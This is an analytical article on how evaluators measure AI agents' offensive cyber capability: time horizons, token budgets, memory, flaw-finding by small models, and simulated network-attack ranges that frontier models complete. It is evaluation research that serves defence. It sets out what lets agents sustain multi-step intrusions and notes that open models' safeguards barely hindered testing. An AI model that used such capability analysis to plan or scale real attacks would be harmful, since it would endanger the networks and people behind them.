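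AISI's tasks were also nearly too easy for those two models. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI can't use the suite to measure a model's horizon if the model's success rate never falls to 80%. It keeps the low cap partly because the cap causes enough failures to measure, and partly so that it can compare new models with old ones.

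The human times add further uncertainty. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Doubling the human time may also not always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that developed this kind of measurement. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems, so raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AISI's tasks follow the same pattern, a model with a 16-minute horizon could double it without becoming much more capable.

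Because AISI fixed the budget at 2.5 million tokens, larger budgets can't explain this trend, but they can raise the horizon much further. In its mid-2026 study, AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the frontier's from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 5 months to about 3.

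The 14-hour estimate needs caution because the longest task AISI had described earlier in 2026 was 12 hours long. Unless AISI had added longer tasks, the estimate extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data. The 2-hour estimate is surprisingly low, since Mythos Preview had solved every one of the longest tasks with the same 2.5 million tokens. It may come from a trend fitted to several models, or failures on shorter tasks may have pulled it down.

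As a rough guide, though, the estimates suggest that less than a year of model development lengthened the horizon about as much as a twentyfold increase in token budget. At 2.5 million tokens, the horizon rose from 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 to about 2 hours for the frontier models of mid-2026, a 7.5-fold increase. Giving those frontier models 20 times as many tokens multiplied their horizon by another 7.

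### The "10M token context"

Lyptus Research, a small Australian non-profit, found a similar effect. Its report, quoted in *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), covers 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. Lyptus uses a 50% success rate, which gives longer horizons than the 80% rate AISI uses. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours.

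These results used 2 million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With a budget of 10 million tokens for the whole run, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours. That budget is nearly ten times what even GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out months later, can take in one call. Blockchain.News' *Latest Analysis* (2026) mistakenly attributed the rise to a "10M Token Context" and concluded that large context windows make agents much more productive.

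The size of the rise is also uncertain. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, states that Lyptus gave the larger budget only to the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so the model got a second chance as well as more tokens. If it had a 50% chance of solving a task, retrying after each failure with the same budget would raise its success rate to 75%. According to the summary, the longest task in the seven benchmarks Lyptus used was 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon, like AISI's 14-hour one, seems to be an extrapolation.

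The shortcut may have been taken to save money. On the grant page *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*, Sean Peters, whose work led to the founding of Lyptus, puts spending on model access at about $10,000. An earlier version of the research, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), found that the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and a doubling time of about 5 months. That horizon isn't comparable with the 3.1 hours reported for early 2026, because the earlier work gave models a single attempt at each task and the later work used different tasks and better human timings. Comparing them anyway would imply a doubling roughly every two months, much faster than either study's own trend.

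### How tokens grow with human time

Despite these problems, the estimates agree fairly well on how much a larger budget helps. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, making the budget *k* times as large multiplies the horizon by *k*ᵇ. The last column of the table gives the value of *b* that each pair of results implies.

| Estimate | Success rate | Tokens | Horizon | *b* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
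| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5M to 50M | 40 min to 4 h | 0.60 |
| AISI, mid-2026 frontier | 80% | 2.5M to 50M | 2 h to 14 h | 0.65 |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2M to 10M | 3.1 h to 10.5 h | 0.76 |

With *b* at 0.65, doubling the budget makes the horizon about 57% longer.

AISI also compared the time a skilled human would need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It reports a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't specify whether tokens are a power of time or time is a power of tokens. A task that takes a human twice as long would need 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens in the first case and 2 to 2.7 times as many in the second.

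AISI's examples favour the second reading. AISI writes that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and week-long work billions. On the first reading, an hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which is too few to get from thousands to millions. On the second reading, an exponent of 0.7 gives 60^(1/0.7), or about 350 times as many, so a one-minute task might take 5,000 tokens and an hour-long one 1.7 million. In the table, time is also a power of tokens, and the exponents are much closer to 0.7 than to its inverse, 1.4. But even on the second reading, a 40-hour working week would not take billions of tokens, so the examples are probably very approximate.

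Using only the successful run with the fewest tokens for each task leaves out much of the waste in a typical run. If even these runs take more tokens when the task is longer, the work itself probably requires them. But this method can only include tasks that some agent solved within the limit. The long tasks on AISI's graph may be the ones that happened to need relatively few tokens, in which case the number of tokens required actually rises faster with human time than the fitted line does.

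Human time is a poor predictor of how many tokens a model will use on an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared expert difficulty ratings with token use on 500 programming tasks and found a modest rank correlation of 0.32. About 11% of the tasks that experts expected to take more than an hour used fewer tokens than the average task expected to take under 15 minutes. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI, which compared tasks over a much wider range of lengths. A task that takes a week will nearly always need more tokens than one that takes a minute, even if 10-minute and hour-long tasks often overlap in token use.

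A low token cap affects long tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A failure at 2.5 million tokens would therefore have been very weak evidence about whether a model could complete it.

### The budget and the window

When testers change only the budget, they isolate the effect of letting a given agent continue. A larger budget mostly gives the agent more calls. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents perform over budgets of 100 million tokens, counts cached tokens every time the model reads them and notes that the context window limits how many tokens each step can add to the count. At 100,000 tokens per call, a 50-million-token budget allows 500 calls. The agent can use them to test more ideas and recover from errors, even if it doesn't remember everything it did earlier.

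A simple calculation shows when the length of the window can matter. Suppose each call adds *a* tokens to the transcript and the harness drops nothing. After *n* calls, the transcript contains *an* tokens and the model has read about *an*²/2 in total. A budget of *B* tokens therefore runs out when the transcript reaches a length of about

√(2*aB*)

If each call adds 2,000 new tokens and rereads all the earlier ones, a budget of 2.5 million tokens runs out after about 50 calls, when the context has reached 100,000 tokens. That would have fitted into the 200,000-token window that Anthropic already offered in 2023. Filling a million-token window on the same budget would require an average of 200,000 new tokens per call. If AISI's cap counts repeated reading, as the budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' paper do, longer windows can have contributed very little to the growth in horizons at 2.5 million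 tokens, though better use of the text already in the window could have contributed.

At 50 million tokens the same calculation gives about 447,000 tokens, enough to overflow many windows but not the largest. At that length, how an agent handles its history could make a real difference. In their main experiments, however, McFadyen and colleagues compacted every model's transcript once it passed 130,000 tokens, and they describe the protocol for the cyber runs as nearly identical. The limit applied even to GPT-5.4, which had a window of about a million tokens. The results therefore show what models can do with many calls and a modest window, without measuring what the rest of a long window would have added.

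AISI also could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, even by comparing models with the same type of harness. A harness may suit one model better than another, and a newer model may write better summaries when the harness compacts its transcript. Between mid-2025 and late 2025, success on Irregular's hardest tasks, which include combining several vulnerabilities, rose from near zero to about 60%. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, better training data, and changes to the harness and tools. It also reports that models still did badly at keeping track of a network as the context window filled up.

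Even an experiment that changed only how much history the model can see would be hard to budget fairly. If each agent had 50 million tokens and each call added 2,000 tokens to the transcript, an agent that kept its whole transcript would get about 224 calls, while one whose harness held the average call at 100,000 tokens would get 500. The agent with the longer memory could then do worse simply because it had fewer than half as many chances to act. Giving both agents 500 calls would make their chances equal, but the one with the longer memory would use about 250 million tokens, five times as many as the other.

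## Experiments on memory and long-context errors

A long context window helps an agent only if the model uses what is in it. Researchers test this by placing facts in long texts and asking about them, and a few have examined where long hacking runs go wrong. Recall improved so much during 2026 that the best models can now retrieve facts from almost anywhere in a million-token window, at least when told what to look for. Security studies of memory are fewer and smaller, and the most careful one found that an older model failed mostly for reasons other than memory.

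### Recall near a million tokens

In a test called MRCR v2, a model reads a long conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as asking repeatedly for a poem on the same subject. The model then has to reproduce the reply to one specified request. Matching keywords isn't enough, because the replies all look alike. The hard version has eight such requests.

The table combines scores on the hard version from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), CodingFleet's *Context Window Lie* and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

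| Model | Shorter text | Near a million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (128K–256K) | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% |

Small differences between the scores mean little, because some of the scores in the last column are averages for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, and developers may have used different settings. Large differences are more informative. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra have windows of almost the same size, but GPT-5.4 lost 63.4% of points near the top of its window, while GPT-6 Astra lost 3.7%. Recall can also get worse from one release to the next, as it did between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

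Errors in recall matter more when an attack depends on several findings. Suppose each score were the chance of recalling any one finding, and that errors were independent. An agent that needed four findings would recall all four about 30% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 73.8%, and about 86% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. Both estimates are probably too low for real attacks, since a password and a folder name are easier to tell apart than eight poems on the same topic.

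### Reasoning over long text

Models do worse when they have to combine facts than when they only have to find them. In a test called GraphWalks, the prompt lists the links between many points. In one task, the model names every point that links directly to a given point, and in another it follows links outward for several steps. The F1 score reaches 100 only if the model names all the right points and no wrong ones.

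At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the one-step task and 79.4 on the longer one, according to Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's system card. Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 on the longer task. At 256,000 tokens, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on that task and Opus 4.8 scored 85.9. GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 on it at a million tokens, although its recall score at about that length was 74.0%.

The longer GraphWalks task is perhaps the general test most like tracing an attack path. But its prompt lists every link, while an intruder has to discover the links and judge whether they are usable.

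Scores usually fall gradually at first as texts get longer. In *ATLAS* (2026), a test of 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens, most models lost about the same number of points each time the text doubled in length, up to 128,000 tokens. Between there and a million tokens, some lost only 5 to 15 more points, while others collapsed. Models that reason before answering held up better. In *CorpusQA* (2026), a test with questions about whole collections of documents, even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three models tested at a million tokens, fell from 80.2 at 128,000 tokens to 50.7 at a million.

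The difficulty of the questions also affects how well models handle long contexts. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier versions, but all did much worse as the difficulty rose. A model may therefore be reliable on one task at 128,000 tokens and unreliable on another of the same length.

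A model's advertised context window is the amount of text the provider will accept. Its usable context can be defined as the longest text at which the model still reaches a chosen score on a chosen task, so it has no single value. If the required score on MRCR v2 is 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol passes only up to 512,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra passes over the whole range. If the required score is 70%, both models pass over the whole range.

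Irrelevant text in the context can also harm a model's performance. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models mathematics problems either alone or with other material in the context. With the added material, scores on a set of olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15% across four models, and the models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems. If agents behave the same way, a window full of old command output could make a model think less carefully about its next step. Compaction could then improve the model's reasoning as well as save money.

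### Full transcripts and memory systems

*AgentLongBench* (2026) compared external memory with keeping the full history in the context window. Its agents solve puzzles by combining constraints from many earlier interactions. Keeping the full history worked better at most lengths. The memory system MemoryOS was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind as the history grew, and ordinary document search gave steady but lower scores.

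The researchers explain that solving the puzzle requires every past constraint, so a memory system that misses one breaks the deduction. But a hacking attack usually depends on only a handful of findings, and most of the transcript is useless. A selective memory should therefore hurt performance less in hacking, provided it keeps the right findings.

The full history wasn't reliable for every model either. Grok 4.1 scored above 50 with up to 2 million tokens, but GPT-4.1 fell below 30 at 1 million.

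Few security studies make direct comparisons. *LLMs as hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2026) tested whether models could gain administrator rights on about a dozen deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. The experiments varied how much history the model saw, how the harness managed that history and whether the model received general hints. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 33% to 83% of the machines depending on the setup, compared with 75% for professional testers. Llama 3 never got above 33%. Hints helped, and so did having the model keep a running record of what it had learned.

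The result shows that memory management can matter a great deal to a given model. But GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and with a dozen machines, each one accounts for about 8 percentage points of the score. Each machine also tests a single weakness, so the study provides little evidence about connecting several weaknesses.

*Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) argues for a much bolder claim, that when people say AI can't chain attacks, they really mean "a context window can't hold a chain". Dos Santos stores an agent's findings as a graph, with links showing which finding makes another step possible. In a simulated company network, a query to the graph returned an eight-step path to full control. Three findings rated medium on their own became critical once the graph showed where they led. Returning only the path took about 98% less text than rereading the whole record.

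These results come from one run on made-up data, and dos Santos says they are not a controlled benchmark. He excludes the question of whether a model can reliably build the graph from raw output. Building the graph is the difficult part, because a person or program has to recognise that one finding enables another before a query can return the connection. The eight steps would also have fitted easily into any modern context window.

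Even the 98% saving would reduce costs by less than the figure suggests, because Anthropic already discounts cached input for Claude Fable 5.2 by 97.5%. A graph may still help a model that loses track of information in its transcript. Testing this would require running the same agent on the same networks with and without the graph and comparing success rates.

### Where long security runs fail

A failed run doesn't show whether an agent forgot something or never found it. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, separated the two by recording when each agent first saw the information it would need later. In their main task, an agent finds a randomly generated value on a small simulated system, carries out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then uses the value to finish.

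Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 5. At most one of Flash's ten failures could have come from forgetting, because the value appeared in only 6 of Flash's runs and Flash succeeded in 5 of those.

The researchers first tried to test memory directly by reminding Flash of the value after it had seen it. Only two of five matched pairs of runs got far enough to compare, and in both pairs Flash succeeded with and without the reminder. The researchers then found that in the failed runs, Flash often kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been exploring others. They wrote a short message explaining which kind of service was which, and a control message of the same length with no useful information.

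The experiment tested the messages on 92 new versions of the task with 8 intermediate actions, running each version with the useful message, with the control message and with neither. Excluding runs that broke down for technical reasons left 87 pairs of useful-message and control runs. Flash saw the value in 95.4% of runs with the useful message and 65.5% with the control. In 32 pairs, Flash saw the value in only one run, and in 29 of those it was the run with the useful message. If the messages were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2.6 times in a million.

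With the control message, Flash saw the value in 57 of 87 runs and finished the task in 56, so perfect recall of the value could have added at most one more success. The useful message, which corrected a mistaken idea about the system, raised the number of successes to 82.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the pattern reversed. The new model saw the value in 90 of 91 runs with the control message but in only 72 with the message that was supposed to help. Across all conditions, it succeeded in only 36.1% of the runs in which it saw the value, compared with 97.6% for the older model.

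Memory could therefore matter much more for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 50 of the 91 control runs, the model saw the value and still failed, but the study doesn't establish why. Some of the failures may come from the harness, which limited each reply to 1,024 tokens and stopped a run after 12 formatting errors in a row. The researchers set those limits for the older model, and a newer one that writes longer replies might reach them more often.

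The runs were also short by current standards. Each agent had at most 120 turns, so the model itself could write no more than about 123,000 tokens. The study is better evidence about how agents use information already in their context than about how much they retain when a run exceeds the context window.

Another of the tasks shows that a test can seem to measure memory when it doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find a secret and use it later, and it succeeded in 4 of 5 runs of the short version but only 2 of 5 runs of the long one. All five long runs found the secret, but three failed because they didn't find a route that the agent had to discover only in the long version. The two runs that found the route used the secret correctly.

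### Small models and a well-known flaw

The most widely discussed evidence that finding flaws doesn't require much memory or a particularly capable model comes from the security company AISLE. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could recover a good deal of the same analysis.

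All eight models Fort tested found the FreeBSD flaw in a single call. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which was harder, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Fort writes that GPT-OSS-120b recovered the "core chain", meaning the chain of reasoning behind one flaw, not an exploit chain.

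AISLE has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a system that uses several models to find and fix flaws, and Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system rather than the model. The company also says it is joining Cohere, an AI developer.

Fort gave each model the vulnerable function on its own, with background information and often a hint. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw pointed to the faulty part of the program's logic. The models had no tools. Fort asked some of them how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he didn't test their answers. He acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would find in a fully autonomous search.

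The models also raised false alarms. At a reader's suggestion, Fort ran the repaired FreeBSD code through seven of the models, most of them three times. In 13 of 19 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Repaired code probably looks more suspicious than ordinary safe code, but a model that raised false alarms at a similar rate across an operating system would be useless for searching it.

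Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured the effect of selecting the code in advance. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, gave five models either the whole file or only the vulnerable function, eight times each. On the FreeBSD flaw, the three leading models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) recognised the problem in all 24 runs with the function alone, though none met every condition for the top score. With the whole file, they gave the right function as their main finding in only 2 of 24 runs. On the OpenBSD flaw, the same models were partly or fully right in 16 of 24 runs with the function alone and in none with the whole file.

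The FreeBSD file has 1,653 lines, or roughly 17,000 tokens at about ten tokens a line. That would have fit in the context window of the larger version of GPT-4 in 2023. The models missed the flaw even though it was in their context windows, so a longer window would not have helped.

Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, gave six models the whole FreeBSD file instead of the hand-picked function. It used a simple automated pipeline that had a model describe the file, look for flaws and then check its own findings several times. This table compares the tests on that flaw.

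| Test | What the models received | Runs that found the flaw | False alarms on repaired code |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fort, first test | Function and background | 8 of 8 | 13 of 19 |
| Semgrep, three leading models | Function | 24 of 24 | – |
| Semgrep, three leading models | Whole file | 2 of 24 | – |
| Fort, follow-up | Whole file, with pipeline | 13 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

GPT-5.4 read the same file in both companies' tests, and found the flaw in 2 of Semgrep's 8 runs and all 3 of Fort's. If the differences between the tests had no effect, five successes spread at random over the 11 runs would include all three of Fort's about 6% of the time. The companies also graded the answers differently, but the comparison still suggests that repeated checking and better instructions helped the model find a flaw in code it had already been given.

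The follow-up doesn't fully answer the objection about search. Fort tested the known flaw on its own file and argued that a larger scan would find it too, because the pipeline reads every file separately. But a scan also produces false findings in other files, and the false-alarm column includes only reports of this flaw. When Fort ran the pipeline on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, hundreds of findings survived its automatic checks. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 ranked highest and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. All the scans and tests together cost less than $100. It isn't clear whether the known flaw would have ranked high enough to be reviewed.

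An outside attempt had mixed results. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran the pipeline on about 50 files with two open models. Both appeared to miss the flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result.

Other comparisons support the narrower claim that the strongest model isn't always the best at finding flaws. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 code in chunks and reported progress on several of Anthropic's examples. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* searched whole codebases for one kind of flaw, which lets users open other people's records. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws found, behind an open model that cost $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method, and Mythos was looking for many other kinds of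 flaw at the same time.

Fort and Vidoc Security both got models to find flaws by giving them less text at a time, which is evidence against the idea that finding individual flaws depends on a long memory. The results don't show whether connecting flaws depends on one, because a pipeline that examines each file separately doesn't require the model to retain a weakness from one file while it examines another.

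### Lost findings and wrong ideas

More memory should help most when an agent has found something useful and then lost it, for example through compaction. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows. The agent can recover a password or a test result even if no summary mentions it. A record of failed attempts should also keep an agent from repeating them. OpenAI's announcement doesn't compare the same agent with and without the feature, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

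Some repeated work has causes other than forgetting. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept trying the same login in runs short enough that its earlier failures were probably still in its context. Its attempts were based on a wrong assumption about the system, and a more complete record of failed logins would not necessarily have corrected that assumption.

More memory only partly makes up for poor choices about what to keep. A searchable archive lets an agent retrieve what it didn't keep, but only if it searches for the right thing.

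A model with the whole run in its window might notice a connection without searching. The recall tests don't measure this, since their prompts specify which item to find. Semgrep's whole-file test comes closer, because the models had to look for any vulnerability without being told where to look. They usually missed the right one in about 17,000 tokens, less than 2% of a million-token window. Those models are from early 2026, and later ones may well do better. But near-perfect recall scores are weak evidence that a model will notice two harmless-looking details that are dangerous together when they are among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

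## Simulated network attacks

Cyber ranges come closer to testing whether a model notices such connections. In a range, an agent gets a goal, such as taking control of a simulated company network, and must work out the steps itself without being told which findings will matter later. Before April 2026, no model had completed either of AISI's two ranges. By December, two models had solved a much harder range in every run they finished.

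### What a range adds to a puzzle

In a capture-the-flag task, the solver knows that a weakness exists and often roughly where to look. In a range, most of what an agent finds does not help the attack, and one step often depends on the result of another. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that even expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles but completed the easier of the two ranges in only 3 of 10 attempts.

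Short tasks have also become too easy to separate the strongest models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on small, self-contained challenges. On those that simulate network attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the scores were 100% and 85%. But on AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

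### Why long chains fail

A small difference in reliability at each step can become a large difference over a whole attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing them all is:

0.95³² ≈ 19%

Now suppose the agent can retry each step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, and the chance of completing the attack is:

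(1 − 0.05²)³² ≈ 92%

An agent that never retried would need to be 99.75% reliable at each step to do as well, so noticing and recovering from failures can matter more than rarely failing.

Real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty. If 31 steps always succeed and one succeeds 19% of the time, the whole attack still succeeds 19% of the time, but allowing a retry raises that to only about 35%. If the agent fails because it doesn't know how to do something, a retry may not help.

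Dependence between steps can also help. An agent that forms an accurate picture of the network early on will probably do better at everything afterwards. Suppose half of all runs start well and have a 99% chance of success at each later step, while the other half have a 91% chance. The average chance is still 95%, but about 39% of runs complete all 32 steps, twice as many as if every run had a 95% chance at each step.

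Memory failures can create both kinds of dependence. An agent that loses a password may fail at every later step that requires it, however often it retries. An agent that keeps no record of its failed attempts may repeat them, so its retries aren't independent. Better memory could therefore bring an agent closer to the 92% figure, but so could better judgement about why a step failed.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

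AISI's first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company network to taking it over completely. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, followed by Opus 4.6 with 16. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, so a tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps. Switching to Mythos Preview, which came out two months later, added another six.

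The April results also show that difficulty is spread unevenly along the path. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. If all steps were equally hard, a 30% completion rate would require a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and the unfinished runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. They got further, which suggests that a few hard steps later in the path stopped most of them.

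Mythos Preview didn't complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

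The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would do at least that much better about 18% of the time. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, but it could be small. If all 32 steps are equally hard, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% is enough to raise the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

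More tokens helped some models on The Last Ones much more than others. AISI's April report found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, using data from the newer checkpoint, found that it levelled off before the limit, at a high but not perfect average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, but the researchers think it had reached the limits of its ability, so more tokens would probably not have helped. The three other models they examined were still improving at 100 million tokens.

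The completions are also some evidence that an agent can follow a long attack path without keeping the whole run in its context window. If the harness compacted the transcript at 130,000 tokens and each call added 2,000, using the minimum of 30 million tokens needed to complete the range would involve about 7 rounds of compaction, and using the full 100 million about 23. At the 90% survival rate per round assumed earlier, an unremarkable detail would last through 7 rounds about 48% of the time and 23 rounds about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview completed the range anyway, so it probably either kept the important details in its summaries more reliably than that or found them again.

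### Cheaper models on the same range

Open-weight models have made similar progress some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, from June 2026, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months during most of 2025. AISI considers the comparison on ranges less reliable than that on short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

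GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. AISI points out that a model could stall like this because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Forgetting is only one possible reason a model might fail to sustain a plan.

The prices differed far more than the results. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an operator could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which had stopped improving before the token limit. If a model can't get past a particular step, all 71 runs may stop there. AISI based these prices on the developers' own rates but ran the open models through other providers, so its actual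 costs may have differed.

Cheap open models matter to defenders even when they lag behind closed ones, because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor everyone who uses them. The two models' safeguards did little to impede AISI's tests. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns that open models may not match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with the same delay.

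### Zero Energy

The designers of The Last Ones planted a route through it and knew that every step was possible, so an agent that kept looking in the right places would eventually find something. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, so the agent had no guarantee that a way through existed.

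Zero Energy imitates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which later urged organisations to reassess their resilience in light of the results, reviewed the design. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which gives these results:

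| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports the same counts and costs. The counts are consistent with AISI's statement that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early.

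GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, both about a third of the median. Some reports contrasted that time with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 notes, this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would take.

AISI observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools, whereas earlier models had mostly applied known techniques. AISI calls the Astra models' approach "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its ranges before.

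Part of the fall in cost between the two models comes from OpenAI's lower prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's list price is 60% lower than GPT-6 Astra's for cached input and 20% lower for everything else. If AISI used list prices and nearly the whole bill was for cached input, the price cut alone would lower the cost from $429 to $172, almost exactly the newer model's median. If most of the bill was for new input and output, the price cut would lower it only to $343, and GPT-6.2 Astra must have used about half as many tokens. The median time also fell by 64%, which prices can't explain, so the newer model must have worked faster, needed fewer steps, or both.

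Very different ways of handling memory could also lead to the same cost. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens, a quarter of them written by the model. At list prices, $168 then pays for about 440 calls if the harness keeps the whole transcript, which would grow to about 880,000 tokens and just fit into GPT-6.2 Astra's window. If compaction holds the average call at 100,000 tokens, $168 pays for about 2,300 calls, ignoring the cost of the summaries.

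Both versions of the run would process roughly 200 million tokens, twice the limit on The Last Ones. But if AISI's estimate left out the caching discount, $168 would cover about 20 million tokens at most. Cost and success rate alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a long context window, good summaries or a large budget made the attack possible.

### A head start and no defenders

A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold in the network. The results therefore don't show that either model could have broken in from outside. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

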